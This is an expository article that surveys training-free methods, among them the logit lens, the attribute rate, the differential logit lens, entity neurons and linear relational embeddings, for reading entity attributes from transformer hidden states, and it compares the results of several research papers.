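# Reading Entity Attributes from a Language Model's Hidden States Without Training

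## What is extracted, from where, and what counts as training-free

Large language models store many facts in their parameters. When a model processes the name of a person, place or company, it computes a series of internal vectors for that name, and researchers can often recover facts from these vectors before anyone asks the model a question. Some recovery methods train a second system to interpret the vectors, but the methods described here require no training and instead reuse the model's own output matrix, derivatives, or ability to continue a text.

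If a model continues "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet", it must hold that fact somewhere, but the continuation doesn't show when the model retrieved it. The vector for "Davis" may already have contained the fact, along with "jazz" and other attributes, or the model may have retrieved it only after the words "plays the". An extraction method tries to turn the vector at "Davis" into words.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

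The models in question are transformers. A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 and GPT-J, two older open models on which much of this research rests, have vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens, and the name "Pietro Mennea" comes out as four of them: "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". The model replaces each token with a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, 28 of them in GPT-J. In the notation of Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, layer $\ell$ adds two updates to the vector at position $i$:

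$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

The term $a_i^{\ell}$ comes from attention, the only component that moves information between positions. Attention uses only the current position and earlier ones. The term $m_i^{\ell}$ comes from a small feed-forward network, usually called an MLP, which processes each position separately. The running total $x_i^{\ell}$ is the *hidden state* at that layer and position.

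After the last layer $L$, the model multiplies the hidden state by the *unembedding*, a fixed matrix $W_U$ with one row per vocabulary token. This gives every token a score, and the softmax function converts the scores into next-token probabilities, $p = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U x^{L})$, leaving out a normalisation step that most models apply first. The model has no built-in step that translates an intermediate state into words. A *readout* is any procedure that does this.

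For an entity whose name spans several tokens, researchers usually read the hidden state at the last one. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so in "Miles Davis" only the state at "Davis" can draw on the whole name. Geva and colleagues give this as their reason for the choice.

Because a hidden state can reflect only the text up to its own position, whether a reading precedes the question depends on word order. In "Miles Davis plays the", the question comes after the name, so it cannot have influenced the state at "Davis". In "The capital city of England is", the question comes first, so the state at "England" may already reflect it. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, also put solved examples before the name, which reveal what kind of fact is wanted. To check whether this mattered, they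 took states from prompts that contained only the name, and got similar results.

Hernandez and colleagues write facts as triples, such as (Miles Davis, plays the instrument, trumpet) and (Carol Jantsch, plays the instrument, tuba). The three parts are the *subject*, the *relation* and the *object*, and the object is the attribute to extract. Some readouts take the relation as given and return a candidate for its object. Others receive only the subject's state and return the highest-scoring words without their relations, which a human reader has to supply. For example, when Geva and colleagues applied the output matrix to GPT-J's state for "Joe Montana", the top tokens included "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired".

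### Three targets of comparison

If a readout returns "trumpet" for Miles Davis, whether that counts as a success depends on the standard used to judge it, and published experiments use different standards.

One target is the *gold object*, the answer that a dataset lists as correct. It is an imperfect proxy for the truth about the world. For example, the dataset of Hernandez and colleagues lists only one object per subject even where several would be correct, as with fruits that come in more than one colour.

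Another is the *model's answer*, the top next token when a prompt asks for the relation, whether or not that token is correct. It depends on the prompt as well as the model. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler et al., 2026) obtains it by prompting the model with eight solved examples of the relation, one per line, followed by the subject, and taking the top next token.

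Another target is what the model writes about the entity in free generation, when the prompt mentions no relation. Rohweder and colleagues let the model write 90 tokens after "{} is best known for", with the entity's name in the gap, and another 90 after an opening that promises some facts about the entity. They then record whether any distinctive word of the gold object appears in either text. The object's *prominence* is the share of subjects for which one does.

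These targets can differ in practice. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J the false sentence "The capital city of England is Oslo" twice and had it complete a third copy. The model almost always repeats the falsehood on prompts of this kind, but a readout applied to the last mention of the subject had the true object among its top three tokens in 71% of cases. A readout of "London" matches the true object and the answer the model would have given without the distraction, but not the word the model produced.

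Capitals also show the gap between prompted answers and free text. OLMo-3-7B, the main model of Rohweder and colleagues, gave the right capital for at least 22 countries when prompted. In free generation, the capital appeared for only 29% of the 24 countries in the dataset, and a person's father for 11% of the people. A readout that returned every capital would score perfectly against the gold objects but would poorly predict what the model writes about a country in free generation.

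A reading can also match the model and still be false. Gottesman and Geva (2024) report in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token* that Pythia 12B, an open model, answered 12 questions about George Washington with an average accuracy of 0.67. The reference source supported 74% of the 35 claims in the model's free text about him. One unsupported claim was that he was educated at the College of William and Mary. A readout that gave "William" as his place of education would match the generated text but be wrong according to the record.

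When a model's output is wrong, its hidden states may not favor the correct answer either. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) compared correct answers with false ones that the model produces by association, and found that both depend on the same internal components. It concluded that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling stored knowledge, not whether the result is correct. *Inside-Out* (2025), however, trained a classifier on hidden states to judge candidate answers, and found cases where it ranked the correct answer above the wrong ones even though the model practically never generated that answer over large numbers of samples. The two findings are compatible because a hidden state can encode a correct fact that the output omits, but can also encode a wrong one in the same form.

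### Where training begins

Training here means optimising parameters, that is, adjusting them until some measured error is small. A *training-free* readout does not do this, but it may still use examples, averages and a choice of layer.

The most common trained method is the probe, a classifier that takes a hidden state as input and predicts a property. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) trains one logistic regression probe per layer to predict a subject's object, and each probe can only choose among the objects in its training examples. Gottesman and Geva's probe, KEEN, estimates the share of questions about an entity that the model answers correctly, rather than naming an attribute. It computes $\sigma(\theta \cdot z)$, where $z$ is a vector of features from the entity's hidden states, $\theta$ is trained to make the output approximate that share, and $\sigma$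 maps the result to between 0 and 1.

The tuned lens keeps the whole vocabulary as its range of outputs but learns a translation into the last layer's format. In the version that Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested, linear regression finds the matrix $A$ and vector $b$ that minimise

$$\sum_{s} \lVert A h_s^{\ell} + b - h_s^{L} \rVert^2$$

over a set of training texts $s$, where $h_s^{\ell}$ and $h_s^{L}$ are the states at layer $\ell$ and at the last layer. The model's unembedding then does the rest.

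Larger trained decoders answer in sentences. One example is the activation oracle, which *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) defines as a language model trained to take another model's hidden states as input and answer questions about them. *Activation Oracles* (2025) used about a million training examples and fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Fine-tuning took 10 GPU-hours for an 8-billion-parameter model and 90 for a 70-billion-parameter model.

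The main argument for avoiding training is that a probe may learn to solve the task itself from its labels, in which case its accuracy overstates what the hidden state contained. Hernandez and colleagues cite this problem when they contrast their method with probing. A readout without labels can't learn the task from them, but something other than the hidden state may still contribute to the answer. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that in *patching*, where one inserts a hidden state into the model's run on another prompt, the layers after the insertion can add information that the inserted vector did not contain.

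Researchers disagree about what counts as training-free. Hernandez and colleagues approximate the model's step from subject to object by a *linear relational embedding* (LRE), a linear map plus a constant, which they build from the model's derivatives at eight example subjects. They describe this as avoiding a training process entirely. Ghandeharioun and colleagues, in their comparison of methods, list the same technique among those that need training data. Both descriptions are fair, because the LRE needs examples but no optimisation. Hernandez and colleagues also fitted a linear regression to eight examples as a baseline. Regression chooses its map to reduce the error on those examples, while the LRE averages derivatives without using the error. The distinction is less clear for another of their baselines, which adds the average difference between object and subject states, because an average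 is also the constant that minimises squared error.

Rohweder and colleagues' terminology is confusing in a different way. They write that their readout, the *entity lens*, "is trained", although the procedure only averages derivatives. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) had already used the name "Entity Lens" in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* for a method that does involve training. For each layer, they learn a *task vector*, an artificial input that prompts the model to write out an entity's name when it receives only that vector and the entity's hidden state. They fit the vector with cross-entropy, the standard loss for language models. The two methods also have different outputs. Given the state for "Eiffel tower", the lens of Morand and colleagues should return "Eiffel tower", while the training-free lens of 2026 should return words that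 the model associates with the tower.

### What training-free methods still require

Methods that involve no optimisation still require choices. The simplest readout, the *logit lens*, applies the unembedding directly to an intermediate state, so the user chooses only the layer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes the *Jacobian lens*, which multiplies the state by an averaged *Jacobian* before applying the unembedding. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives that describes how a small change in an earlier state alters a later one, and computing the average requires a body of text. The other families need prompts, and some also need example entities.

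| Readout | What the user must supply |
|---|---|
| Logit lens | A layer |
| LRE (Hernandez and colleagues) | A prompt for the relation, eight example subjects with their objects, a layer for each relation, a scaling factor |
| Jacobian lens (Gurnee and colleagues) | One thousand prompts resembling pretraining text, a layer |
| Entity lens (Rohweder and colleagues) | The neutral prompt "{} is known for", reference entities of the subject's type, a layer |
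| Patching (Ghandeharioun and colleagues) | A target prompt and a position in it, a source layer, a target layer |

A reported score may be inflated if the experimenter chose the layer by comparing scores. When Rohweder and colleagues computed LREs, they tried six layers and six scaling factors for each relation and kept the best of the 36 combinations, as measured on the same subjects that produced the reported score. They describe the resulting figures as in-sample estimates. For a relation with 24 subjects, one more correct answer raises the score by about four percentage points, so the best of 36 settings will look somewhat better than it would on fresh subjects. Their entity lens avoids this problem because it uses one layer, fixed in advance, for every relation. Ghandeharioun and colleagues use a scoring rule that favors their own method. They count a patched state as a success if the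 correct object appears in the output for any target layer, which in GPT-J allows 28 attempts, while the competing probe gets one.

### The shared dataset

Most of the experiments use a dataset that Hernandez and colleagues assembled. It covers 47 relations and just over 11,000 facts in four categories. Each relation has a prompt template, such as "[s] plays the", where the subject's name replaces [s].

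| Category | Relations | Facts | GPT-J correct | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 26 | 9,696 | 4,652 | The Space Needle is in Seattle |
| Commonsense | 8 | 374 | 219 | A banana is yellow |
| Linguistic | 6 | 806 | 507 | The past tense of "close" is "closed" |
| Bias | 7 | 213 | 96 | A doctor is a man |

The bias category records stereotypes that a model may have absorbed, so its "correct" objects are not facts about the world. Six of the factual relations come from Wikidata, a public database, and the rest come from CounterFact, an earlier set of facts for research on model editing. Hernandez and colleagues wrote the other three categories themselves.

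The relations differ greatly in size. The one linking a person to their mother has 994 entries, while the one linking a first name to its associated gender has 19. Five relations hold over 40% of all the facts, so an average over relations can differ considerably from an average over facts.

Research groups also use different parts of the collection. Hernandez and colleagues score only the facts that the model under test gets right, which for GPT-J is about half. For those facts, the gold object and the model's answer are the same, so either can serve as the target. Rohweder and colleagues include facts the model gets wrong and score against the model's answer, but they use only the 28 relations whose subjects are named entities, because "{} is known for" makes little sense after a verb or an adjective. Ghandeharioun and colleagues kept facts whose object appeared within the model's next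 20 tokens and dropped relations with too few examples, which left 12 relations and 1,453 data points. Percentages from these papers are therefore not directly comparable, even for the same relation.

Scoring usually checks only the object's first token. If a model's vocabulary splits "Washington" into tokens starting with "Wash", only "Wash" has to match. This suits readouts that end in the unembedding, because they score single tokens, but it counts "University" as a full answer for anyone whose university's name starts with that word. Patching can generate longer text, so Ghandeharioun and colleagues look for the object anywhere in the first 20 tokens of output.

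## How attributes reach an entity's hidden state, and reading them with the output vocabulary

When GPT-2 continues "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple", it has to combine the entity, Beats Music, with the relation, "is owned by". Geva and colleagues traced where in the network this happens and described it in three stages. In the early and middle layers, the MLPs add information about the entity to the hidden state at the last token of its name, a process they call enrichment. Information about the relation then moves to the final position, where the model predicts the next token. In the upper layers, attention heads extract the relevant attribute from the entity's hidden state and add it to the state at the final position.

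Enrichment would explain why a readout can find facts in the hidden state at the entity's name alone, because the model adds many attributes to that state regardless of which one is relevant to the rest of the sentence. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, still describe this as the standard picture. They also say that later work found several mechanisms at the subject, relation and final positions, whose contributions add together.

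### Blocking attention to the name

Blocking attention between two positions shows whether the prediction depended on that connection. For each model, Geva and colleagues took about 1,200 factual queries that the model answered correctly. They stopped the final position from attending to either the subject's tokens or all the other tokens, and measured how much the probability of the answer fell.

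An attention head scores every pair of positions and converts the scores into weights with a softmax. To block position $r$ from reading position $c$ after layer $\ell$, the experimenters set the corresponding entry of the attention mask to minus infinity in every head $j$, which makes the weight zero:

$$M_{rc}^{\ell+1,j} = -\infty$$

They blocked several neighbouring layers at once (nine in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J) because information blocked at only one layer could already have crossed at an earlier one.

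Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers cut the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens, which express the relation, cut it by 35% to 45%, and this effect peaked at earlier layers, so the relation seems to reach the final position before the subject information does. In GPT-2, blocking the last token of the name usually reduced the probability by 50% to 100%, even when one of the name's other tokens stayed visible. Leaving only the last token visible usually preserved the prediction.

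GPT models rely heavily on the first position in the text, whatever token is there, and this partly determines the size of these effects. When Geva and colleagues left the first position unblocked, the largest drop from blocking the subject shrank from 60% to 40%. In layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J, the effect of blocking the relation shrank from about 20% to under 5%. The separate peaks for relation and subject remained.

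### The logit lens

Attention blocking shows when information moves but not what it contains. To inspect the contents, Geva and colleagues used the logit lens:

1. Run the model on a text that contains the entity and save the hidden state $h_\ell$ at the last token of the name, at layer $\ell$.
2. Apply the normalisation that the model normally applies before its output matrix.
3. Multiply the result by the unembedding $W_U$.
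4. Sort the tokens by score, or apply a softmax to obtain probabilities.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) writes the procedure as

$$\mathrm{logit\ lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)).$$

Each token's score is the dot product of its row in $W_U$ with the normalised state. A token scores highly when the state has a large component in the direction of its row.

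The logit lens is plausible because each layer only adds to a running total. If an early layer adds something in the direction for "hockey" and later layers leave it in place, the output matrix can detect it early. The method's main weakness is that it assumes a direction at layer $\ell$ has the same meaning at the last layer, which amounts to using the Jacobian lens with the identity matrix in place of the Jacobian.

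The lists of words read out for Mark Messier, a former ice hockey player, change considerably with depth. Geva and colleagues left stopwords and word fragments out of these lists.

| Model | Layer | Some of the top tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (48 layers) | 25 | Jr, Sr, era, senior, Clarence |
| GPT-2 | 35 | Hockey, NHL, Rangers, Canucks |
| GPT-2 | 40 | NHL, Hockey, Canucks, retired |
| GPT-J (28 layers) | 13 | Jr, Archives, ice, ring |
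| GPT-J | 17 | hockey, NHL, Canadian, Toronto |
| GPT-J | 22 | NHL, National, hockey, Jr |

"Jr" and "Sr" often follow a man's name, but they are not facts about Messier. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, describes the logit lens as primarily an estimate of the token the model will predict next. The reading at the end of a name therefore mixes words about the entity with words that could continue the sentence.

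### Why early layers are hard to read

At layer 25 of GPT-2, none of the top tokens for Messier were related to hockey. The model may not have added the information yet, or the state may contain it in a form that the output matrix does not map to hockey-related tokens.

Work on the tuned lens, which learns a translation for each layer, supports the second explanation. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the plain logit lens failed to produce plausible predictions for the open models BLOOM and GPT-Neo. It attributed the difficulty of reading intermediate states to "representational drift", meaning that different layers may represent the same feature differently. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) calls the failure at middle layers well documented and attributes it to a rotated basis. If layer 5 encodes "hockey" along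 one direction and the vector for "hockey" in $W_U$ points along another, their dot product can be small even though the information is present.

Geva and colleagues acknowledge that projection only approximates what a state contains, especially in early layers, so a blank or generic reading from those layers is weak evidence that an attribute is absent. Ghandeharioun and colleagues instead insert the state from each layer into another prompt and have the model describe the entity, which avoids applying the output matrix directly to that state.

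### The attribute rate

Geva and colleagues devised a score, the *attribute rate*, that they could compute for every subject, because a list of plausible words for a few famous people is weak evidence. They first build a set $\mathcal{A}_s$ of words that are likely to concern the subject $s$. They use a standard search algorithm to retrieve 100 paragraphs from English Wikipedia and keep those in which the subject's exact name appears in the text or in the page or section title. This leaves 50 to 60 paragraphs per subject on average. They split these paragraphs into tokens and remove duplicates, stopwords and tokens shorter than three characters, which leaves roughly 1,100 tokens.

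They then project the subject's hidden state onto the vocabulary and take the set $\mathcal{T}$ of the 50 highest-scoring tokens. The attribute rate is the share of these that also appear in the Wikipedia set:

$$\text{attribute rate} = \frac{|\mathcal{T} \cap \mathcal{A}_s|}{|\mathcal{T}|}, \qquad |\mathcal{T}| = 50$$

If 20 of the 50 tokens appear in the Wikipedia set, the rate is 40%. Since the set contains about 2% of the vocabulary, 50 tokens drawn uniformly at random would score about 2%.

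At the last token of the name, the rate rose through the layers to nearly 50% in both models. It was much lower at the first token of the name, the token after the name and the final position. It was also far lower for the input embeddings, the vectors the model assigns to tokens before any layer runs. The best single token embedding from each name averaged 19.3% in GPT-2 and 28.6% in GPT-J, while the average of a name's embeddings scored 4.1% and 11.5%.

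To find the source of the increase, Geva and colleagues set either the MLP updates or the attention updates to the last subject token to zero for ten consecutive layers. Removing the early MLP updates lowered the attribute rate at layer 40 of GPT-2 by about 88% on average, while removing attention updates lowered it by less than 30%. Removing ten layers of updates is a crude intervention that could lower the rate just by disrupting the model, but the much smaller effect of removing attention updates suggests that general disruption is not the whole explanation. Measuring at layer 40 also avoids the layers where projection is least reliable.

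Individual MLP neurons give a more direct view. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the state, scaled by the neuron's activation, and the output matrix can project that vector onto the vocabulary too. For Leonard Bernstein, one strongly active neuron in layer 4 of GPT-2 promoted "violin", "rehearsal", "opera" and "composer". Geva and colleagues found such cases by hand and did not measure how common they are.

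The attribute rate measures relatedness and doesn't check whether a word is true of the subject. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, the top tokens in GPT-2 included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". Wrong words like these would still count if they appeared in the retrieved paragraphs. A high rate also doesn't guarantee that the top tokens include a particular attribute.

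### Subtracting what other entities share

Many top tokens reflect the type of entity or the position in the sentence. In *Contrastive Projection*, Tuomi (2026) reports that the logit lens at intermediate layers is dominated by generic tokens that the model would predict for almost any input. To remove them, he subtracts one prompt's hidden state from that of a closely matched prompt before projecting, which cancels whatever the two share.

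The *differential logit lens*, as Rohweder and colleagues define it, applies this idea to entities. It subtracts the mean state of $n$ reference entities from the state of the entity of interest:

$$W_U\left(s_e - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\right)$$

Here $s_e$ is the hidden state for the entity and $s_1, \dots, s_n$ are the states for the references, all from the same layer. If we ignore normalisation, each token's new score is its score for the entity minus its average score for the references, because multiplication by $W_U$ is linear. Suppose "country" scores 9 for Russia and averages 9 for the other countries, while "Moscow" scores 6 for Russia and averages 1 for the others. The plain logit lens ranks "country" first. After the subtraction, "country" scores 0 and "Moscow" scores 5.

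The subtraction can also remove true attributes. If all the references are basketball players, "basketball" loses most of its score for another basketball player. Rohweder and colleagues found that a related readout, which subtracts references in the same way but also uses derivatives, was quite sensitive to the choice of references. They therefore use references of the same type as the subject, such as other countries for a country. They compare both projections with other readouts in seven models.

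Tuomi also tested how much the words depend on the particular network. Five networks that differed only in their random initial parameters represented the same distinction, but reading it with the output vocabulary gave almost entirely different tokens, with an overlap of 0.08 between the top-ten lists. Different word lists are therefore weak evidence that two models represent different things.

### Attention heads that extract attributes

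The output matrix can also project the update that an attention layer adds at the final position. Geva and colleagues count an *extraction event* when the top token of this projection is the token the model finally predicts. The extraction rate is the share of queries with an extraction event in at least one layer. They measured this rate with full attention and again with the final position blocked from attending to particular tokens.

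| What the final position could not attend to | GPT-2 | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing blocked | 68.2% | 76.7% |
| All tokens of the subject | 30.2% | 27.8% |
| Only the last token of the subject | 37.7% | 41.1% |
| All tokens outside the subject | 31.5% | 45.6% |
| Everything except the subject's last token and the final position itself | 44.4% | 34.8% |

Without direct access to the subject, the extraction rate fell by more than half in both models. Some extraction remained, perhaps because the hidden states of the words after the name already contained information about it. Blocking the whole name also lowered the rate more than blocking only its last token, so earlier tokens of the name contribute information that a readout at the last token could miss.

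The heads do more than copy the top word from the subject's state. At each extraction event, Geva and colleagues measured the predicted attribute's rank in the logit lens reading of that state. The average rank was 999.5 in a vocabulary of about 50,000. A few poor ranks can raise the average, but it shows that the predicted attribute is often far outside the top 50, even when many of those 50 words concern the subject.

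Enrichment still matters for extraction. When Geva and colleagues gave the attention layers subject states from earlier layers, the extraction rate fell by up to 50%. The attention heads' weights also contain associations. In 30.2% of GPT-2's extraction events and 39.3% of GPT-J's, the predicted attribute was among the top ten outputs that at least one head's weights produced for a token of the subject's name. One head in GPT-2 maps "van" to "Dutch", "Netherlands" and "Amsterdam", which helps with the theologian Philippus van Limborch but would apply to any name containing "van". Reading the subject's state alone would miss an association that the model adds only during extraction.

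An attention layer's update is the sum of its heads' updates, so researchers can examine each head separately. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) lists tokens that two heads promote in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. The examples are a basketball player, a German city and a reggae song.

| Entity | Head 5 in layer 18 | Head 3 in layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Kawhi Leonard | Clippers, Niagara, Raptors | NBA, basketball, Clippers |
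| Detmold | Westfalen, Lancaster, Volkswagen | Germans, German, Germany, Westfalen |
| Boombastic | Jamaican, Reggae, Jamaica, Caribbean | reggae, Jamaican, music, song |

The same two heads work across very different types of entity. Their outputs cover a narrower range of attributes than the subject's full state, but still include several at once, and they contain errors such as "Lancaster" for Detmold.

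These heads also attend more strongly from the final position to entities the model knows. Ferrando and colleagues classed an entity as known if the model gave at least two of its attributes correctly, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They used a sparse autoencoder, a trained tool that breaks hidden states into separate directions, to find a direction that is active for unknown entities. Adding that direction to the state of a known entity reduced the attention it received. The reduction was significantly larger than for a random direction in nine of ten tests in Gemma 2 2B, but in only one of ten in the larger Gemma 2 9B. So in at least some models, extraction depends on a signal of familiarity as well as on the attributes in the state.

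### Neurons for individual entities

If early MLPs enrich the entity's state, particular neurons may start the process. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, searched for MLP neurons that respond to one entity across different prompts, such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". They standardised each neuron's activation against 399 generic prompts to obtain a value $z$, and ranked all neurons by

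$$S = \frac{(\mathrm{mean}\ z)^2}{\mathrm{std}\ z + \epsilon},$$

where the mean and standard deviation run over the prompts about that entity and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The score is high for a neuron that activates strongly and consistently. The top neuron became the candidate "entity cell".

They applied this to 200 popular entities. In Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, 99% of the candidate neurons were in layers 0 to 5 of 28. The procedure ranked neurons from all layers together, so it could have picked candidates from any layer.

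The first causal test suppressed each candidate by multiplying its activation by a factor that ran from 1 down to −3. Suppressing Barack Obama's neuron lowered the model's recall score for Obama from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 candidates, 131 passed, meaning that suppression substantially harmed recall of the matching entity without general damage to the model.

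The second test asked whether activating an entity's neuron is enough to make the model recall facts about that entity. The experimenters replaced the entity's name in a question with "X", set the hidden vector at X to an average over entities, and then activated one entity's neuron. They counted a success if the first token of a correct answer was among the model's top five. On 109 questions that the model could answer with the real name, the success rate was 63.3% with the matching neuron, 1.8% with another entity's neuron, and 1.8% with the average alone. They chose the activation strength separately for each entity from nine values, which they acknowledge may overstate the result.

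The evidence is much weaker in other model families, as their counts of entities show.

| Model | Passed suppression (of 200) | Of these, also passed activation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |

Some neurons also respond to more than one entity. In Qwen2.5-7B, Madrid shares its top neuron with the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Troy shares one with Helen of Troy, which suggests that some neurons respond partly to the words in a name. But most misspellings of "Barack Obama" activated the same top neuron, and versions of "Paris" in several scripts also shared one, so the neurons don't simply detect one exact string. Yona and colleagues interpret the neurons as access points to facts that the model stores elsewhere.

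### Attributes as parts of one vector

A state can contain many attributes at once if each one occupies its own directions. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, study this possibility in a one-layer transformer that memorises random facts about $N$ subjects and $R$ relations. In their theoretical construction, a subject's embedding is a stack of $R$ blocks, and each block encodes the answer to one relation. One can write this as a sum,

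$$s_x = \sum_{r=1}^{R} P_r\, a_{g_r(x)},$$

where $g_r(x)$ is the correct answer for subject $x$ and relation $r$, $a$ is the code for that answer, and $P_r$ places the code in the block for $r$. The MLP then acts as a selector. Its units output zero for negative inputs, so the relation in the query can switch off every block but one. The embedding needs a dimension proportional to $R \log N$, which grows slowly as the number of subjects increases.

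Training produced similar solutions. With 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, models with learned embeddings memorised every fact with 128 dimensions, while those with fixed random embeddings needed 512. When the embeddings were learned, a separate linear map for each relation recovered the answers from the subject embeddings almost perfectly. Ravfogel and colleagues then froze the trained MLP, invented new random facts and rewrote the subject embeddings to encode them. The MLP retrieved many of the new facts without further training, so it had learned a general way to select an attribute.

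Their synthetic setting leaves out many complications found in real models, including multi-token names and correlated facts. Ravfogel and colleagues note that in real models the structure may appear only in intermediate layers, which would fit the enrichment account. To test this, they trained linear probes on five pretrained models, one for each relation and entity category, to predict the output matrix row for the answer's first token. They scored the probes by mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by the correct token's rank, so a correct token in second place contributes 0.5.

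For facts about people, the linear probes' score rose from 0.44 at the input embeddings to 0.69 at the best layer. This increase supports enrichment, and the probes do not assume that every layer uses the output matrix's format. The score of 0.44 shows that they can recover some answers even from the embedding of the name's last token, perhaps because a surname gives clues to nationality or language. The evidence from pretrained models is correlational, since Ravfogel and colleagues tested the selection mechanism causally only in the synthetic models.

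### Words without their relations

If a hidden state combines attributes in this way, the logit lens can return many of them but does not show which relation each one belongs to. It gives each token a single score, which sums contributions from every coordinate of the state. A high score for "Paris" when the lens is applied to a person's name could come from a birthplace, a workplace or a place of death. The lens cannot select one relation because it applies the same matrix for all of them.

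Models themselves can also confuse a subject's relations when they have too few dimensions to keep them apart. Ravfogel and colleagues trained synthetic models with only 24 to 48 dimensions for 16 relations. In 78% to 84% of their errors, the models gave the same subject's answer for a different relation, compared with 0.37% expected by chance.

In ordinary prompts, much of the information about the relation comes from outside the entity's state. Popovič and Färber trained probes to tell five relations apart at the position just before the object. Using the contributions of individual attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B, the probes reached 91.1% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. With only the contributions from the subject's last token, accuracy fell to 64.6%. The subject's state therefore gives some indication of the relation, perhaps because certain kinds of entity go with certain relations.

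A single token can also be ambiguous. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the example of "photo", which could refer to photographs or be the first part of "photoperiodism". Readers of the list have to guess the full word as well as its relation to the entity, and their background knowledge can make a wrong guess look convincing.

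## Reading one relation with a linear approximation of the model

A prompt can separate a person's birthplace from their workplace, which the logit lens can't do. Given "Miles Davis plays the", the model extracts the instrument from the name's hidden state but not most of the other attributes. A linear relational embedding (LRE) approximates this step using the model's derivatives at a few other musicians. Hernandez and colleagues took the term from a scheme that Alberto Paccanaro and Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 2000, which represents relations between concepts as matrices.

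### From derivatives to a linear map

Take a prompt such as "[s] plays the" and choose a layer. Let $s$ be the hidden state at the last token of the subject's name at that layer, and let $f(s)$ be the last-layer state at the end of the prompt, which the model decodes into its answer. The function $f$ covers everything in between, including the attention heads that read the name and the MLPs that process the result. It isn't linear, but a smooth function is nearly linear close to any given point. Near a reference subject with state $s_i$, the first-order Taylor expansion is

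$$f(s) \approx f(s_i) + J_i(s - s_i) = J_i s + \big(f(s_i) - J_i s_i\big).$$

Here $J_i$ is the Jacobian of $f$ at $s_i$. Its entry in row $j$ and column $k$ is the rate at which coordinate $j$ of the output changes with coordinate $k$ of the subject's state. GPT-J's states have 4,096 coordinates, so each Jacobian contains more than 16 million numbers.

An expansion around one musician would be accurate only for musicians with similar states. Hernandez and colleagues therefore average over eight:

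$$W = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} J_i, \qquad b = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} \big(f(s_i) - J_i s_i\big)$$

The full procedure for one relation is:

1. Choose eight reference subjects and their objects.
2. For each one, write a prompt that lists the other seven as solved examples and ends with the reference subject and the relation. Run the model, record $s_i$ and $f(s_i)$, and compute $J_i$.
3. Average to obtain $W$ and $b$.
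4. For a new subject, compute $Ws + b$, apply the model's final normalisation and unembedding, and take the top token.

Averaging gives the right $W$ and $b$ if the model's computation is a linear map plus an error, and both the error and its derivative average to zero across subjects. Hernandez and colleagues state these conditions as an assumption and test them only indirectly, by checking how well the resulting map predicts the model's answers.

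The method isn't very sensitive to the choice of examples. For most relations, performance began to level off after five examples, and Hernandez and colleagues could fit at most eight on their graphics card. They built their maps only from facts the model gets right, but Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, found that examples the model answers wrongly work about as well. That makes sense if the derivatives describe how the model looks up an instrument, whether or not it finds the right one.

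Computing a full Jacobian takes one pass through the model for each coordinate of the state. Rohweder and colleagues avoid this by computing only the product of $J_i$ with a particular vector, which takes a small fixed number of passes.

### The scale factor

The averaged map tends to predict changes that are in the right direction but too small. Hernandez and colleagues attribute this to layer normalisation, which rescales states to a standard size, so that a longer input vector doesn't produce a correspondingly longer output. To measure the shortfall, they followed the straight line from one subject's state to another's and compared the actual change in output with the change that $W$ predicts. The actual change was about 2.5 times the predicted one for athletes' sports and 4.2 times for countries' capitals.

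They compensate by multiplying $W$ by a constant $\beta$:

$$\mathrm{LRE}(s) = \beta W s + b$$

On GPT-J, average faithfulness across relations was 43% at $\beta = 1$, 59% at $\beta = 2.25$ (the value adopted), and 52% at $\beta = 5$. At $\beta = 0$ the map's output does not depend on the subject, so it returns the same token every time. That token still matched the model's output for 17% of subjects on average, because some relations have only a few possible objects.

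Rohweder and colleagues scale the constant as well, which makes the role of $\beta$ easier to see. They replace $b$ with $b_\beta$, the average of $f(s_i) - \beta J_i s_i$, and the map becomes

$$\beta W s + b_\beta = \operatorname{mean}_i f(s_i) + \beta \operatorname{mean}_i J_i (s - s_i).$$

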